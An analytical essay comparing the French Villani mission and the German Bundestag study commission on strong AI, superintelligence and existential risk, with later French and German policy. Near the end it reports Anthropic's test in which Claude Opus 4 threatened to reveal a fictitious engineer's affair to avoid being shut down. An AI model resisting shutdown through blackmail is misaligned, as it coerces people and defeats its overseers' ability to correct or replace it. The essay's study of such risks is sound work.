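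The Villani mission thought strong AI was still very far off, and offered a conversation with the best chatbot of the day as proof. It called the prospect "highly unlikely anytime soon", which is a judgement about timing. Earlier in the booklet, after quoting the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, it had remarked that no human activity seemed to be out of reach for AI. Read together, the two passages present strong AI as a coherent goal at an unknown distance rather than a myth.

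The Villani mission also noted that "experts and regular citizens alike" passionately debated whether strong AI would be destructive or beneficial, even though it was unlikely to be built. The mission attributed this to science fiction and to a habit of fearing new technology, since earlier inventions had raised similar fears. The report does not include the reasons the experts gave.

The team then wrote that policymakers and regulators are nevertheless already urged to consider the fundamental questions that the development of AI brings about. This sentence is about jobs, although in context it looks like a concession about strong AI. It goes on to mention projections of a dramatic effect on employment, and the next sentence calls this tricky for regulators, who are little accustomed to "such speculative topics". According to the report, the state must already act on jobs even though the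 topic is speculative, yet the report leaves existential threats alone because they are speculative.

The booklet has the term "strong AI" twice, in a single paragraph. It never mentions the singularity, superintelligence or existential risk.

### Villani before the parliamentary office

Villani spoke about the myths surrounding AI in one of his two appearances before OPECST, on 7 December 2017, halfway through the mission. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, he said that every technological revolution comes with myths, which often precede it, and that AI had a few powerful ones that hardly ever changed. He named the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the AI that enslaves humanity in *The Matrix*, and the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system. He wanted to add to these myths and calm anxiety in Europe. He allowed that fear could do some good by rousing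 people from complacency, and that some harsh commentators had usefully jolted French institutions. But he said small firms were already rejecting AI equipment because they feared losing control of their craft or being dominated by foreign powers.

The whole passage is about the effects of fear. The fear that keeps a small manufacturer from buying software differs from the one in *The Matrix*. It is fairly reasonable, and close to what Villani himself said about dependence on American companies.

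Jean-Michel Besnier, a philosopher at the Sorbonne, took up the point. He said scientists now had to reckon with the mental pictures that AI produces, an idea they would have found odd five years earlier. He accused AI of confiscating the concept of intelligence. He had long taught that human intelligence meant resisting automatisms, starting with instinct, but now everyone associated intelligence with algorithms. Villani largely agreed. He replied that computer scientists in the 1950s had hoped to turn human intelligence into an algorithm, and that cognitive science had since moved well past that, but the public still compared the brain to a computer. He said France needed to put the newer understanding into stories, novels and films. Both men treated the fear of intelligent machines as a cultural problem, and neither asked how likely such machines were.

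At the end of that hearing Villani said that people must not become the slaves of AI, explaining that he meant people taking decisions that technology dictated to them, not AI imposing its law. He had just discussed APB, the program that allocated university places, and complained that politicians had hidden behind it. This is the same idea of control as in the report.

Villani was blunter in April 2018, when he introduced the part on ethics. He told the members that "pour maintenant et pour longtemps" (for now and for a long time) the danger was not the singularity or AI becoming autonomous. He said that he, his whole team and all the experts in Europe who worked on these subjects were convinced of this, "y compris les plus grands experts mondiaux comme Yann LeCun" (including the world's greatest experts, such as Yann LeCun). According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, he then said the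 things to fear were business practices that nobody had discussed beforehand or that widened inequality, and deliberate manipulation, such as the targeted messages that Cambridge Analytica was accused of sending to voters.

Villani's claim about the experts was wrong. Bostrom and Armstrong, who worked at Oxford, both appear in the report from which his team had started. His team's own booklet, published the month before, says that experts were debating the matter passionately. Most European researchers in machine learning probably did share his view, and his claim would have been largely sound if he had said "most".

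His confidence about "a long time" is also odd, given that he had admitted misjudging AI himself. In December he told the office that some ten years earlier he had warned a close collaborator who was moving into AI that not much happened in the field and that it might have no great future. He said he had been "complètement dans l'erreur" (completely wrong). He added that neural networks had come back in 2012 after the best experts had taken them for a dead end, and that revolutions in this field arrive faster than scientists are used to. Having seen the experts miss that change, he might have hesitated to base a long-range forecast on their agreement.

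Nobody in the room pressed him on this. The members asked about blockchains, medical consultations without a doctor, women in computing, energy use and teacher training. Paula Forteza, a deputy, read out online questions from the public about data, education, open-source software and driverless cars.

### The stories, and two readings of them

Besides complaining about the poverty of the images, Villani printed short stories by two science-fiction writers, Anne-Caroline Paucot and Olivier Paquet, under the heading "Dans l'imaginaire". Two of Paucot's come after the part on ecology. In one, a young man who has used up his energy allowance must spend his Sundays with an old woman he expects to find boring, and they become friends. The other is set in a world of free and unlimited energy, where a man obsessed with travelling as far as possible has to wait two days while a patient mechanic repairs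 his travelling capsule. The mechanic tells him that the capsule's artificial intelligence has become a complete dolt. The characters' trouble comes from rationing in the first story and abundance in the second, and AI is in the background of both.

In *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, Ariel Kyrou (2018), a journalist and essayist attached to a research laboratory at the technical university of Compiègne, discusses others in the collection. In one, a couple quarrel because a robot pizza seller knows their medical data. It refuses the woman a Mexican pizza because she has haemorrhoids, and if she insists, her insurance will cost thirty per cent more. The story is a comic version of the everyday algorithm in Part 5.

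The most relevant story is Paquet's "Impulsion naturelle", set on the island of Oléron. Its heroine owns an artificial cat that learns by itself, stores her personal data and talks to other cats through implants in the trees. In the background, the SuperBrain Project aims to build an AI that its makers leave to develop without direction, like a child whose parents watch from a distance. The characters think it "tout à fait inutile, un jouet pour des chercheurs" (quite useless, a toy for researchers). The networked animals, meanwhile, prove very clever and look after the forest and the sea.

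Kyrou took this as a hint that Europe should build its own picture of AI, made of many connected lives and in tune with its environmental aims, to counter the Silicon Valley dream of a superintelligence that might overtake us. This is his inference from a short story rather than a policy, but it agrees well with what Villani told the office in December. The story is also a little less comfortable than Kyrou's reading, because its benign machines are self-taught and nobody seems to have planned what they do.

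Kyrou regretted that Villani never explained how such images influence the people who build AI, and he gave some evidence that they do. Google sold phones called Nexus, the name of the androids in *Blade Runner*, and in January 2016 Andy Rubin, the founder of Android, celebrated online the "birth" date of one of the film's androids. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, said in the early 2000s that the ultimate search engine would be as intelligent as people, or more so. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012. Kyrou found much of this delirious, but he put a question mark after "absurd" when describing the superintelligent machine, and he wrote that what was impossible yesterday was beginning to look conceivable, if only in the very long term. His examples illustrate Villani's sentence about developers and their representations, and they suggest that some of these people sincerely believed in such ideas.

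The artist Grégory Chatonsky was much harsher. In *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination* he objected to the report's trust in companies, to its belief that AI could repair the ecological damage it causes, and above all to its utilitarianism. He wrote that Villani had noticed the large part fiction plays in the making of AI but had drawn no practical consequence from it, and had proposed no public policy for art in a field where technique and imagination mix. American companies, he argued, understood that innovation is about what people desire. The report's table of contents has no heading for the arts, which supports his criticism. A similar criticism applies to the report's treatment of the singularity, since there too Villani granted that stories influence the technology but left them out of his measures. Chatonsky did not, however, object to the treatment of existential threats.

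### The French position since 2018

France carried out part of Villani's programme for ethics, setting up a pilot committee on digital ethics under the existing bioethics committee in December 2019 and making it permanent in 2024. Meanwhile, the arrival of ChatGPT changed the debate. In November 2023 France signed a declaration at the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The same month, it joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding European rules for such models, preferring codes of conduct.

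That September the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, had appointed a new commission on AI under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Its report of March 2024, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, warned against too much pessimism or optimism, expected no mass unemployment, and asked for about five billion euros a year over five years. Like Villani's, it is mainly a plan for catching up, but it also proposes a world organisation to evaluate and supervise AI systems, which goes further than anything in the 2018 report.

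Its membership is open to criticism on the question of risk. It included LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had publicly ridiculed the idea of an AI takeover, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, which was building large models. Villani had said that all Europe's experts shared LeCun's opinion. By 2023 that claim was plainly untenable, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who with LeCun are usually credited with reviving neural networks, were warning publicly about the risk of extinction. Villani had himself presented the three as a trio in 2017.

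France then took over the series of summits that had begun at Bletchley. It held its summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. The closing statement dealt mainly with access, openness, work and the environment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Ten days before the summit, the government had announced a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA, which brings together the cybersecurity agency, Inria, the national testing laboratory and a group of state experts on digital platforms. Its tasks include testing models and studying systemic risks to national security.

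European law has since gone further than French policy did. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This applies both to Mistral in Paris and to Californian companies selling in Europe. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, lists four such risks, including loss of control over the model.

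## What did the Bundestag's study commission say about strong AI and superintelligence?

The study commission addressed strong AI early in its general report, in the terminology chapter. It thought machines with human abilities very unlikely in the near or medium term, so it limited its work to weak AI. The Bundestag's sixteen-page official English summary does not use the words "strong AI", "superintelligence" or "singularity", or mention any threat to humanity's survival. It states that the commission concentrated on learning systems, but not that it excluded any topic.

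### The judgement on human-level machines

In chapter 1.4, on the use and quality of AI systems, the commission wrote that no existing AI system comes anywhere near human abilities, and that scientists disagree about how close AI systems can ever come to them. It added that such a development "gilt als sehr unwahrscheinlich" (is considered very unlikely) in the short or medium term. It would therefore focus on weak systems that were already in use or whose use seemed realistic within the next few years. Schröder and Röspel reprinted the passage unchanged for their trade-union readers.

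The first of these statements must refer to the whole range of human abilities, because the summary notes that programs have long played chess better than people. In that sense it was correct in October 2020. But a few months earlier OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3, which could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task. It did none of this reliably, but it was a new kind of system, and a commission that looked only at the distance to human level could easily miss it.

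The second statement is more open than anything Villani wrote. The commission did not call strong AI a myth, and it reported a real disagreement among scientists. But it framed the disagreement as a question of how near machines can come to human ability. Someone could take either side without considering whether machines might surpass that ability, as a superintelligence would, although by the commission's own account they had done so in chess long ago.

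It is unclear from the wording who considers the development very unlikely, or how long the medium term is. The commission's groups on business and on work both described the Germany they hoped for in 2030, so the medium term probably meant until about then. If so, the forecast was fairly precise. It was also more careful than Villani's assurance to the French parliamentary office that the singularity would be no danger "for a long time".

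The step from the forecast to the decision is weak, because "very unlikely" is a reason to leave something out only if it would not matter much when it happened, and the passage doesn't discuss how much it would matter. German authorities do not normally reason like this about disasters. In January 2013 the Bundestag received a government risk analysis with a detailed scenario for a pandemic caused by a hypothetical SARS-like virus, which the analysts expected once in a hundred to a thousand years. The commission worked through a pandemic in its last months and added a chapter about it to the general report.

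The commission based its decision to set aside remote possibilities on a forecast, which looks like a finding to later readers. With two years and 38 members, it could reasonably have said instead that it had no time for them. The federal government's 2018 strategy had avoided this problem because it chose weak AI for what the government wanted to fund.

### What counts as an AI system

Critics repeatedly objected to the term "AI" during the commission's work. The summary describes the term as "awkward and emotionally charged" and likely to trigger exaggerated expectations and fears. The commission therefore declined to define AI, but it did describe AI systems as intelligent systems that people design from hardware, software or both to solve complex problems and tasks in interaction with the digital or physical world. These systems collect, process and analyse data and then behave in a way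 that suits the task. The commission calls systems with a body, such as robots, embodied AI.

The description is close to the one that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019, and it is circular in the same way, because it uses the term "intelligent system", which it was supposed to explain. It also matters for strong AI that the description doesn't limit how many kinds of task one system may handle. A machine that matched people in every field would fit it, and only the later decision about focus excluded such a machine.

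The commission then narrowed its subject to learning systems, which is what "AI system" means in the report from chapter 1.4 onwards. It explained that the configuration people give a learning system at the start is only the basis for how it works later. The system uses data to train itself to solve a problem and keeps adjusting how it works, and people often find its behaviour hard to follow.

The commission's definition of its subject included all systems that learn from data and excluded all systems near human ability, although a system could meet both descriptions. The general-purpose models of the following years learned from data and were moving towards human ability. In 2020 no system seemed to meet both descriptions, so the commission had no reason to treat such systems separately.

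The commission came near the subject in two other passages. Among five circumstances that had made AI important, it listed computing power, which had grown exponentially "bisher" (so far). Kurzweil had extended the same curve to 2045, but the commission used it only to explain the present, and the word "bisher" left open whether the growth would last. In the chapter on the environment, the commission cited an estimate that training a very large neural network once could emit more than 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five times what a car emits in its lifetime. (The estimate, by American researchers in 2019, in fact covered a long automated search through many versions of a language model.) The commission had noticed that networks were becoming enormous, but it considered their effect on the climate and recommended efficient computing and the reuse of waste heat from data centres.

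### "Ultimately just a tool"

The best-known phrase in the summary is that AI systems are "a powerful tool, but ultimately just a tool". The commission was writing about discrimination, unequal education and the decline of old industries. It argued that AI can make such problems more visible or worse, but that parliament and government still have to find the political solutions, and can then use AI to carry them out. In that context, the phrase is a sensible warning to politicians who hope software will let them avoid making a decision.

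Calling AI a tool does not answer people who worry about strong AI, because they doubt that somebody will always control it. The commission had limited its inquiry from the start to systems built for specific tasks, which are tools almost by definition. Its two years of debate therefore cannot show that AI as such is only a tool.

In its summary, the commission expected AI to change private and working life far more drastically than before. It wrote that "it is neither possible nor would it make sense to halt" this change, which politics could only shape. Villani had complained about this way of thinking, which he called technological determinism and blamed on Silicon Valley. He wanted the French to believe that they could choose. The German commission also wanted AI to follow European values and feared a society shaped by AI with different ones, but it treated the spread of the technology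 as given. Röspel headed his press release on publication day with the statement that AI is the next stage of digitalisation, a sentence that also appears in the summary. This description presents AI as a continuation of something familiar, which implies that there is no need to expect a break.

The commission did think that states could refuse one application of AI, lethal autonomous weapons. The members who dealt with government and security agreed that the world should outlaw these weapons, but disagreed about whether negotiators should aim at a formal ban. They found the discussion hard because there was no internationally accepted definition. In its summary, the commission recommended that the federal government work towards a worldwide ban in a way that lets as many states as possible take part. This goes further than Villani, who had proposed an observatory and did not want France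 to give up its capabilities before others did. It also means that the commission saw only some AI developments as unstoppable, namely the ordinary uses in which it wanted Germany to lead.

### Ethics and the "almighty" machine

In Chapter 6, on ethics, the commission asked how we want to live in a world with highly developed AI, and what idea of being human we have in such a world. It also gave a reason why ethics matters here that comes close to the worry about advanced AI. Machines, it wrote, can do more and more and are entering human domains, but they do not become more responsible in the process, "denn Verantwortung tragen kann nur ein Mensch" (because only a human being can bear responsibility).

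Bostrom argues something similar in *Superintelligence*, that a machine could become extremely capable without acquiring aims that we would call good. He concludes that its makers must get its aims right before it becomes too capable to correct. The commission concluded instead that if responsibility belongs only to people, the task is to decide which people carry it. The chapter then turns to professional ethics for programmers, rules for auditing, a code for companies modelled on the one for good corporate governance, and better education. This is the right conclusion for a lending program, but it depends on the responsible person being able to step in.

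A few lines later, the commission gave its most explicit reminder of the report's scope by putting "(schwacher!)", meaning "weak!", before "AI" where the report speaks of learning, judging and acting. It warned readers that these words were metaphors, and not to expect from them what they would expect of human learning or judgement. It also considered careful language part of the ethics of AI.

The commission also considered why AI systems have "der Ruf des Allmächtigen und Unergründlichen", a reputation for being almighty and unfathomable. It suggested that people know too little about how the systems and their data work, or about the social rules and ethical principles that surround them. Clear principles, it said, would help people to act and to accept AI. This explanation attributes the reputation to a lack of information, but the commission had written thirty pages earlier that people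 often struggle to follow what learning systems do, so the reputation for being unfathomable was partly deserved. The commission did not discuss the reputation for being almighty any further.

The commission based its list of principles on a study that had counted the values in 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility and avoiding harm (which included safety) in 60 each. The commission adopted the whole framework and singled out eight principles as particularly important: autonomy, being human, trust, the common good, responsibility, transparency, justice and freedom from discrimination. Of the four most common values in the guidelines, only avoiding harm, which would cover a loss of control, is missing from the eight. The commission may have thought it too obvious to need explaining, and risk had its own chapter.

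### Would the risk rules cover a general system?

The fourth chapter of the general report, on risk management, covers what AI systems may do wrong when companies and authorities use them, and who should check. The commission recommended that Germany press for a common European strategy for handling "allgemeinen und sektorspezifischen Risiken" (general and sector-specific risks), developed from the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020. It considered means such as certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments suitable. It also wanted practical help for firms and public bodies that manage such risks.

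It also wanted to avoid placing AI under blanket suspicion ("Pauschalverdacht"). Only high-risk applications should face requirements, and the transparency the state demands should depend on how critical the system is in its particular use. According to the summary, each sector's existing rules should include AI-specific requirements where using AI creates additional risks. The authorities that already know a sector should do most of the supervising.

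The members could not agree that the state should, as a general rule, sort AI systems into risk classes in advance. The Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the government, had proposed this in 2019, with five levels ranging from harmless systems to ones the state should prohibit. The study commission's group on government still wanted every machine learning system used by the state to be classified by risk, with stricter transparency duties for the higher classes.

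Suppose a company offered a system that could do most desk work. It would certainly be an AI system as the commission described one. If a hospital used it for diagnosis, the authority for medical devices would examine that use, and if a bank used it for loans, the financial supervisor would do the same. Each would ask whether the system made its own field riskier. No authority would examine the system itself, because it belongs to no sector until someone uses it. Nor would anyone examine what it does inside the company that builds it, or abilities such as breaking into computers, which are dangerous in every sector and so not specific to any one.

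The commission's phrase "general risks" could cover more than specific applications, and an approval procedure could in principle apply to a model before anyone uses it. But the chapter treats risk as arising from how AI is applied, which suggests a narrower reading. A German reader in 2020 would therefore have found rules for each use of a future strong AI but none for the system itself. European lawmakers took the same approach in 2021 and had to add separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

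The commission saw no urgent need for new liability rules, provided that standards made the processes inside AI systems traceable, so that a victim could prove what had happened. Compensation works for a crashed car or a wrong diagnosis, but it does little about a harm so large that the company responsible could not pay for it.

### Officials who follow the machine

The study commission's most exact account of human control concerns present-day public administration. German law allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only where a statute permits it and prescribes the result that must follow when certain conditions are met. A tax assessment can meet this requirement, but many other decisions leave the official some discretion.

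Here the commission based its argument on Article 19 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees that people can challenge any act of the state in court. A court can review a discretionary decision only if it knows the considerations behind it. The expert systems of the 1980s could supply these because they followed written rules, but neural networks so far cannot. The commission concluded that the state may not use a system for discretionary decisions as long as the system is a black box to outsiders.

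This argument is probably the strongest barrier in the report to handing power to machines. It would exclude a superintelligence as firmly as a crude scoring program, because it doesn't depend on how clever the machine is. Today's language models make it harder to apply, because they produce fluent reasons for anything they decide. Whether those reasons actually produced the decision is an open research question, and under the commission's argument a court would have to ask it.

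A system that only advises an official was a harder case, and existing law did not cover it. The commission reasoned that a recommendation could itself restrict a citizen's rights if it took away the official's freedom to decide. The stronger the evidence that officials follow the system, the more its recommendation would count as an act of the state, and the stronger the case for requiring a law to authorise it. Nobody knew how often officials contradicted such advice, so the commission asked for sociological and psychological studies.

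Villani had the same worry about a judge who finds it easier to follow a score than to argue with it. The French mission responded with the principle that a human must always be responsible. The German commission turned the worry into a measurable question and attached a legal consequence to the answer. It applied this test to benefit offices and town halls, but a similar one would make sense for far more capable systems, which people would presumably contradict even less often.

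### Germany in 2030

The group on business wrote part of its report as a look back from the year 2030. This part describes aims, not a forecast, but it shows what sort of future the members could picture. In this imagined 2030, training had taught people to understand and control AI systems, and had strengthened the abilities that distinguish humans from robots "auch in absehbarer Zukunft" (for the foreseeable future as well). Machines had taken over activities without replacing people. Incomes and wealth were more equally distributed. People spent the time they had gained on caring for relatives, on clubs and on culture.

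The German group also imagined that in ten years AI would have lost its mystery, and that the public would understand it as intelligent software that relieves people of all kinds of tasks. De Ganay and Gillot had already called for a demystified AI in the title of their report.

The group wanted Germany to have two "moonshots" to be proud of by 2030, meaning very ambitious projects that benefit society. It suggested smooth simultaneous translation, and longer healthy lives through better diagnosis and treatment. Phones and headphones already offer a fair version of simultaneous translation. This is a small example, but it suggests that the members, who knew the German AI industry well, set the bar for ambition too low.

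An earlier paper, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), presents the group's interim results from December 2019, which concern start-ups, "sandboxes" in which firms can try ideas quickly, and shared stores of data. A minority thought the state should fund only AI that serves the common good. The groups on mobility and on the media published their interim results in September 2020. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“* (2020) treats ethical and legal questions about traffic as an essential part of the debate. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“* (2020) focuses on keeping public broadcasters relevant to all ages and classes and on helping citizens learn to deal with digital news.

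The members saw an economy that had hardly begun to use AI. Only five per cent of companies told the economics ministry that they used it, and 75 per cent said it was irrelevant to them. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020) gives a slightly later figure of six per cent, with another 22 per cent testing it or doing something similar. These figures measure how fast German firms adopt AI, but they don't measure how fast a few laboratories elsewhere are advancing it, which is what matters for strong AI. The project group thought AI was changing too fast and had too many different uses for lawmakers to settle every detail, and wanted them to concentrate on the basic framework.

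The commission called for monitoring, including reliable projections of AI's effects on the economy and jobs, and a system of goals and indicators under a central body with the power to issue instructions. The labour ministry already had an observatory for the social effects of AI. All of these would detect a strong AI only after it had begun to change the labour market. The summary includes a five-year review of voluntary codes on data protection, but no date for revisiting the forecast on which the commission had based its scope. It lists medium- and long-term research topics including energy, industrial production, smart cities and the effects of personalised messages.

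### What the members quarrelled over

Three of the 71 dissenting opinions are attached to chapters of the summary. One is the objection to the data chapter. In another, twelve members, again Christian Democrats and experts, objected to the chapter on people and society, which covers topics such as political advertising, upload filters and a digital tax on platforms. In the third, the Left's two members of parliament and the expert Florian Butollo dissented on business and work. These disputes follow the usual divisions of German politics, between business and labour or between privacy and the use of data, and neither side had anything to gain from the wording on strong AI.

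Lothar Schröder, the trade unionist who compiled the extracts with Röspel, also rated the report against 21 demands of his union, ver.di, in traffic-light colours: fifteen green, four yellow and two red. The green ones include the demands that AI must be transparent and "nachweislich jederzeit beherrschbar" (demonstrably controllable at all times), that machines must never give people orders, and that the state must rule out dangers from AI in advance by binding rules.

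Taken literally, the first demand, that a system be demonstrably controllable at all times, would hardly allow a system to learn at all. Villani had admitted that nobody could guarantee in advance how a learning system will behave, and the commission conceded that people often cannot follow what such systems do. Schröder was giving his own view of how far the commission had met the union's wishes, and he was thinking of warehouses and call centres. Applied to the most capable systems, though, the demand would have been stricter than any safety law in force today. One of his two red marks was for whistleblower protection, a demand the commission did not take up. This protection matters more for advanced AI than it may have seemed in 2020, because the first people to notice that a system is dangerous are likely to be employees of the company that built it.

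Outside criticism went in the same directions. A commentary on the report in the journal *Wirtschaftsinformatik & Management* is titled *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie und persönliche Freiheit?* ("Is artificial intelligence (AI) a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom?"). That is a serious fear, though it concerns what people in power might do with AI.

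### German positions since 2020

After ChatGPT, the argument over terminology resumed, this time about "AGI". In its 2025 paper on AGI, Plattform Lernende Systeme objected that people use the term for everything from a technical specification to a vision of the future, which inflates expectations and distorts public debate. The study commission had made almost the same complaint about "AI". The complaint is justified, but the vagueness of the term is not evidence about when, or whether, AGI will be developed.

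The network also described strong AI as the full reproduction or simulation of human intelligence, "einschließlich Bewusstsein und Intentionalität" (including consciousness and intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something), which returned to Searle's meaning of the term. The commission had spoken only of abilities, and the government's strategy had also left consciousness out, so the German discussion was clearer on this point in 2018 and 2020 than in 2025. The paper goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified mathematical model of nerve cells, and notes that researchers soon saw that such models captured only a small part of the human original.

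In July 2025 the AfD, the far-right party that was by then the largest opposition group in the Bundestag, raised the question of controlling AI. In *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung*, Jünger, Rupp and colleagues (2025) put written questions to the government about AI systems that act on their own. They argued that experiments had shown that fundamental risks were no longer merely theoretical. Their main example was Claude Opus 4, a model by the American company Anthropic, which in tests had threatened to publish a fictitious employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. The Bundestag printed the government's answer on 22 July and, as is usual, put the questioners' account before it, so that account appears in two parliamentary papers.

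Jünger and colleagues are slightly inaccurate in saying that the model tried blackmail in 84 per cent of the scenarios. Anthropic ran a single invented scenario many times, and the model tried blackmail in 84 per cent of those runs. Claude was playing an office assistant and found emails showing that another system was to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The testers had deliberately left it few other options, so the figure does not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use.

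Claude Opus 4 was not strong AI by the standard of 2020, since nobody claimed that it matched people in every field. Yet in a test, this learning system did what de Ganay and Gillot's "red button" had been meant to prevent. The commission had assumed that questions about machines resisting their users would arise only with machines of human ability, and so could wait. A single experiment showed that a weaker system can raise them too.

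A month later, German science journalists could attend a briefing on whether language models are a path to general AI, a subject the commission had covered in only a few lines. OpenAI had released GPT-5 the week before. The Science Media Center's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025) is the transcript, in which three AI experts answer questions.

On 20 March 2026, the Bundestag debated a motion that called the use of opaque AI systems for discretionary decisions highly problematic. The government's commission on the welfare state had recently proposed such use. The study commission had considered it incompatible with the right to go to court, so a limit that looked settled in 2020 was open again. The motion also predicted "gigantische" effects on work but doubted the promised gains in productivity. In June, the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted the same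 way on the motion in the committee on economic affairs, according to the report to the full house by Schulz, Wagner and colleagues (2026).

On the day the commission published its report, Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, praised it as a "Mammutwerk" (mammoth work) that gave a unique overview of AI, and as a work of reference that would have an effect beyond that day (Bitkom, 2020). Susanne Dehmel, a Bitkom executive, had sat on the commission as an expert.

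In July 2026 the association Bitkom published a position paper with a very different emphasis, *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen*. In the paper's first heading, it called AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 "oder sogar früher" (or even earlier). Bitkom noted that scientists have no agreed definition of AGI and adopted the one in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries. That report defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is nearly what the German government had called strong AI in 2018. Bitkom argued that an AGI scenario would have enormous consequences for the economy, society and security, and that Germany was poorly prepared and had to act now.

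The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. A development can be very unlikely before 2030 and plausible after it, and "plausible" is a weaker word than "probable". Bitkom also has a financial interest, because a national priority usually brings public money and many of its members sell AI. But unlike the commission, Bitkom considered how large the consequences would be and concluded that their size was a reason to prepare, even though it could not date the development. The commission could have reasoned the same way in 2020 without changing its forecast.

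## Whom did each inquiry hear?

Villani's small team heard several hundred people and then wrote its report alone. In Germany, 19 experts sat on the study commission and had the same say over the text as the members of parliament. Other experts came as guests.

### The French list

Villani's report ends with a four-page alphabetical list of the roughly 415 people he heard, with an employer beside almost every name. Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, an article for the newsletter of the Collège de France, a research and teaching institution in Paris, put the total at 450 in France and abroad. She also reported that 1,600 people took part in the public consultation, which the association Parlement & Citoyens ran online. In his foreword, Villani thanked "milliers de citoyens" (thousands of citizens), which somewhat overstates Cassard's figure.

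By a rough count, 180 of the names come from business, including start-ups, trade associations, consultancies and law firms. About 100 people worked for the state, in ministries, agencies, the army or parliament, and a little over 90 were in research. Five represented trade unions. The remaining 40 or so came mostly from associations and informal AI networks. Many cases are debatable (LeCun counts as business here because the list places him at Facebook's laboratory), but business would be the largest group under any reasonable classification.

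The telephone company Orange had six people on the list, as did the ACPR, which supervises banks and insurers. Google and Facebook had three each. The five trade unionists came from the CGT and from the CFE-CGC, which represents managers. None came from the CFDT, the other very large French confederation. The associations included Amnesty International, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and a movement for a basic income. Villani's team also heard the chief rabbi of France, Haïm Korsia.

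The mission heard Yves Cochet, a former environment minister who ran the Institut Momentum, which studies the collapse of industrial society. He expected that collapse within decades. His concern was energy and ecology, so he was presumably a witness for the fourth part of the report, but the mission was evidently willing to listen to someone who predicted a catastrophe. It also heard at least four people from French science fiction: Anne-Caroline Paucot, whose stories are in the report; Ugo Bellagamba, a legal historian and novelist; Jean-Claude Dunyach, an Airbus engineer and novelist; and Roland Lehoucq, an astrophysicist who presided over the Utopiales festival in Nantes.

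Villani listed the written contributions separately, in a little under 120 entries, several of them repeated. Many came from organisations also on the list of people heard, such as Inria, IBM, McKinsey and the managers' branch of the CGT. The new names include the sociologist Dominique Cardon, who had told de Ganay and Gillot that the idea of strong AI was anthropomorphic, and Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had begun to measure which videos YouTube recommends. No institute that studies existential risk sent anything.

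### Witnesses with a view on general AI

Most people on the list had no known opinion about general AI, which is unsurprising for representatives of a hospital federation or a farm software company. Perhaps a dozen had written or spoken about it in public, and most were sceptics.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had just published *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017), where he argued that the singularity has no scientific basis. Yann LeCun thought human-level AI was possible but several breakthroughs away, and saw no reason why intelligent machines would want to dominate anyone. Luc Julia, who had run Siri at Apple before moving to Samsung, thought current methods would never lead to general intelligence. His book, whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence does not exist", came out in January 2019, ten months after Villani's report. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, published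 a manifesto in late 2017 that compared belief in the singularity to a religion.

Jean-Michel Besnier had written against transhumanism since 2009. He worried more that people would simplify themselves to suit machines than that machines would become like people. Nicolas Miailhe had co-founded The Future Society, a think tank that began at Harvard, and was running an online debate on AI governance in the same months as the mission. He wanted international rules for AI and seems to have treated general AI as a serious long-term question for them.

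Villani's team heard Ganascia, Thierry Berthier and Olivier Kempf, the three who had worked out the military crisis scenario that de Ganay and Gillot described. Their scenario was the most concrete French study of losing control of machines.

Of all the people heard, only Stuart Russell did research on how humans could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

### Who is missing

Nobody on the list comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Armstrong worked, although de Ganay and Gillot had met both men a year earlier. The list also includes nobody from two relevant Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the newer Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, or from DeepMind or OpenAI.

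This is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the foreword, the team travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, Regensburg, London, Zurich, Bologna, Lisbon, Tel Aviv and Haifa. The list contains no university or public body from Beijing, Berlin, Zurich, Bologna or Lisbon, and the team is unlikely to have visited all five cities without meeting one. Villani probably left out many of the people he met abroad, which would also explain some of the gap between 415 and 450. The team could have met someone from Oxford or DeepMind in London who is not on the list, but if so, the text shows no sign of the meeting either.

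Absences within France are more significant, because the French part of the list is so long. Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who was then the country's most visible alarmist about AI, is not on it. His *La Guerre des intelligences*, about how people might keep up with ever more capable machines, appeared in October 2017, one month into the mission. Many researchers considered him a showman, and Villani may have agreed. The absence of Raja Chatila, whom de Ganay and Gillot had quoted repeatedly, is more surprising, although CERNA, a research-ethics committee to which he belonged, did send a written contribution.

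### Stuart Russell in the mission and at the summit

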